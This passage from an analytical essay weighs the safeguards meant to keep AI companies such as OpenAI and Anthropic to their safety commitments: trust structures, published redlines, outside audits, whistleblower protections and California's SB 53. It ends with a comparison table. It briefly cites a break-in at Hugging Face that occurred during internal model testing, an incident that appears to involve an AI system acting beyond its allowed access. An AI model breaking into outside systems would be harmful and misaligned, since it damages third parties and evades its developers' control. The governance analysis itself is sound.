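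Fried and Reiter consider the whole arrangement a spectacular failure, but they give little weight to the 20 years it held together. They also think the boycott fell outside the mission the board was supposed to protect, while the directors claimed it was part of that mission. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Their only other example of guardians doing too much is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, and two cases can't show how often this happens.

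Anthropic's failsafe, which has been called a "kill switch", limits the damage that reckless trustees could do to investors, but there is a convincing argument that it also makes timid trustees more likely. Trustees who expect to lose a dispute may give in before it starts, and nobody outside the company would see it.

### Measures that don't need an alarm

A company can publish a redline, or marked-up copy, each time it edits a policy. This takes almost no effort and lets readers see exactly what was removed. To catch gradual drift, readers also need a redline comparing the current version with the original. Anthropic lists no redlines for its two rewrites, where they would be most useful. Even a perfect redline may be published years after the company has changed its practice.

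An outside audit can catch the change in practice, depending on the standard the auditor uses. The yearly check in Anthropic's policy covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so it would miss a test that the company had already shortened in its written procedures. An auditor who also had the original policy and the dates of every test would quickly spot the difference. Auditors can also become more lenient over time, particularly if they depend on the company for their next contract.

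Legal protection for staff who report problems works best when someone already objects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. In an open conflict, these protections let the head of testing take her case outside the company. They help much less with gradual drift, because people who think a shorter test is normal see nothing to report. A company could reach those people with a regular anonymous survey asking all its testers whether they had enough time.

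The same law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which directly addresses the first stage of gradual drift, when practice falls behind the text. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer initially decides which changes are material, so a series of small edits might not trigger this requirement.

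Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The threat of a public finding of a violation probably matters more than the fine. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics claim OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

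Requiring companies to keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less, as the thinner documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for California suggest. OpenAI's California document applies largely to models it deploys externally, while its voluntary framework also covers models it uses internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so the document California can enforce may have barely covered it.

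### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Against gradual drift | In an open fight | Evidence that it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation appoints and removes directors | Weak, because most of them would be judging themselves | Strong on paper | Poor: the old board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned in four days |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt releases | Moderate, if it compares each test with the original standard | Strong before a release | Two formal delays, for unknown reasons |
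| OpenAI's directors consider only the mission | Weak, unless they see a decision as a safety decision | Removes the claim that they owe investors a launch | No public example |
| Attorneys general oversee OpenAI's concessions | Moderate, through regular meetings and annual reports | Strong, because they can go to court | They won the concessions in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust elects most directors | Weak, unless trustees receive regular safety data | Strong if it fills its seats and nobody overrules it | It has appointed directors, but there is no public case of it overruling management |
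| Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of general votes | None, if the founders' own standards slip | Strong against investors while the founders agree | Too new to judge |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Unknown, because early disputes stayed private | Failed against an owner who controlled operations | By its own account, it saved a factory in 2008 |
| Published redlines | Catch changes to the text, often late | Show what the winners removed | Anthropic's old versions let readers trace its lost ASL-4 deadline |
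| Outside audits | Strong, if the auditor uses the original standard | Give objectors independent facts | METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI, which reported fixing some of them |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Weak until someone sees a problem | Strong, because objectors can go outside | No clear case yet |
| Legal duty to follow a framework | Catches practice that falls behind the text | Gives objectors a law to cite | Mixed: companies published frameworks, but thin ones |

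The audit and the power to halt a release would work better together. If OpenAI's committee had to vote whenever a safety test fell below 80% of its original length, the shrinking 30-day test would come to a vote at the second release. The committee might well approve the shorter test, but somebody would have to ask for it and give a reason, and the minutes would record who agreed.
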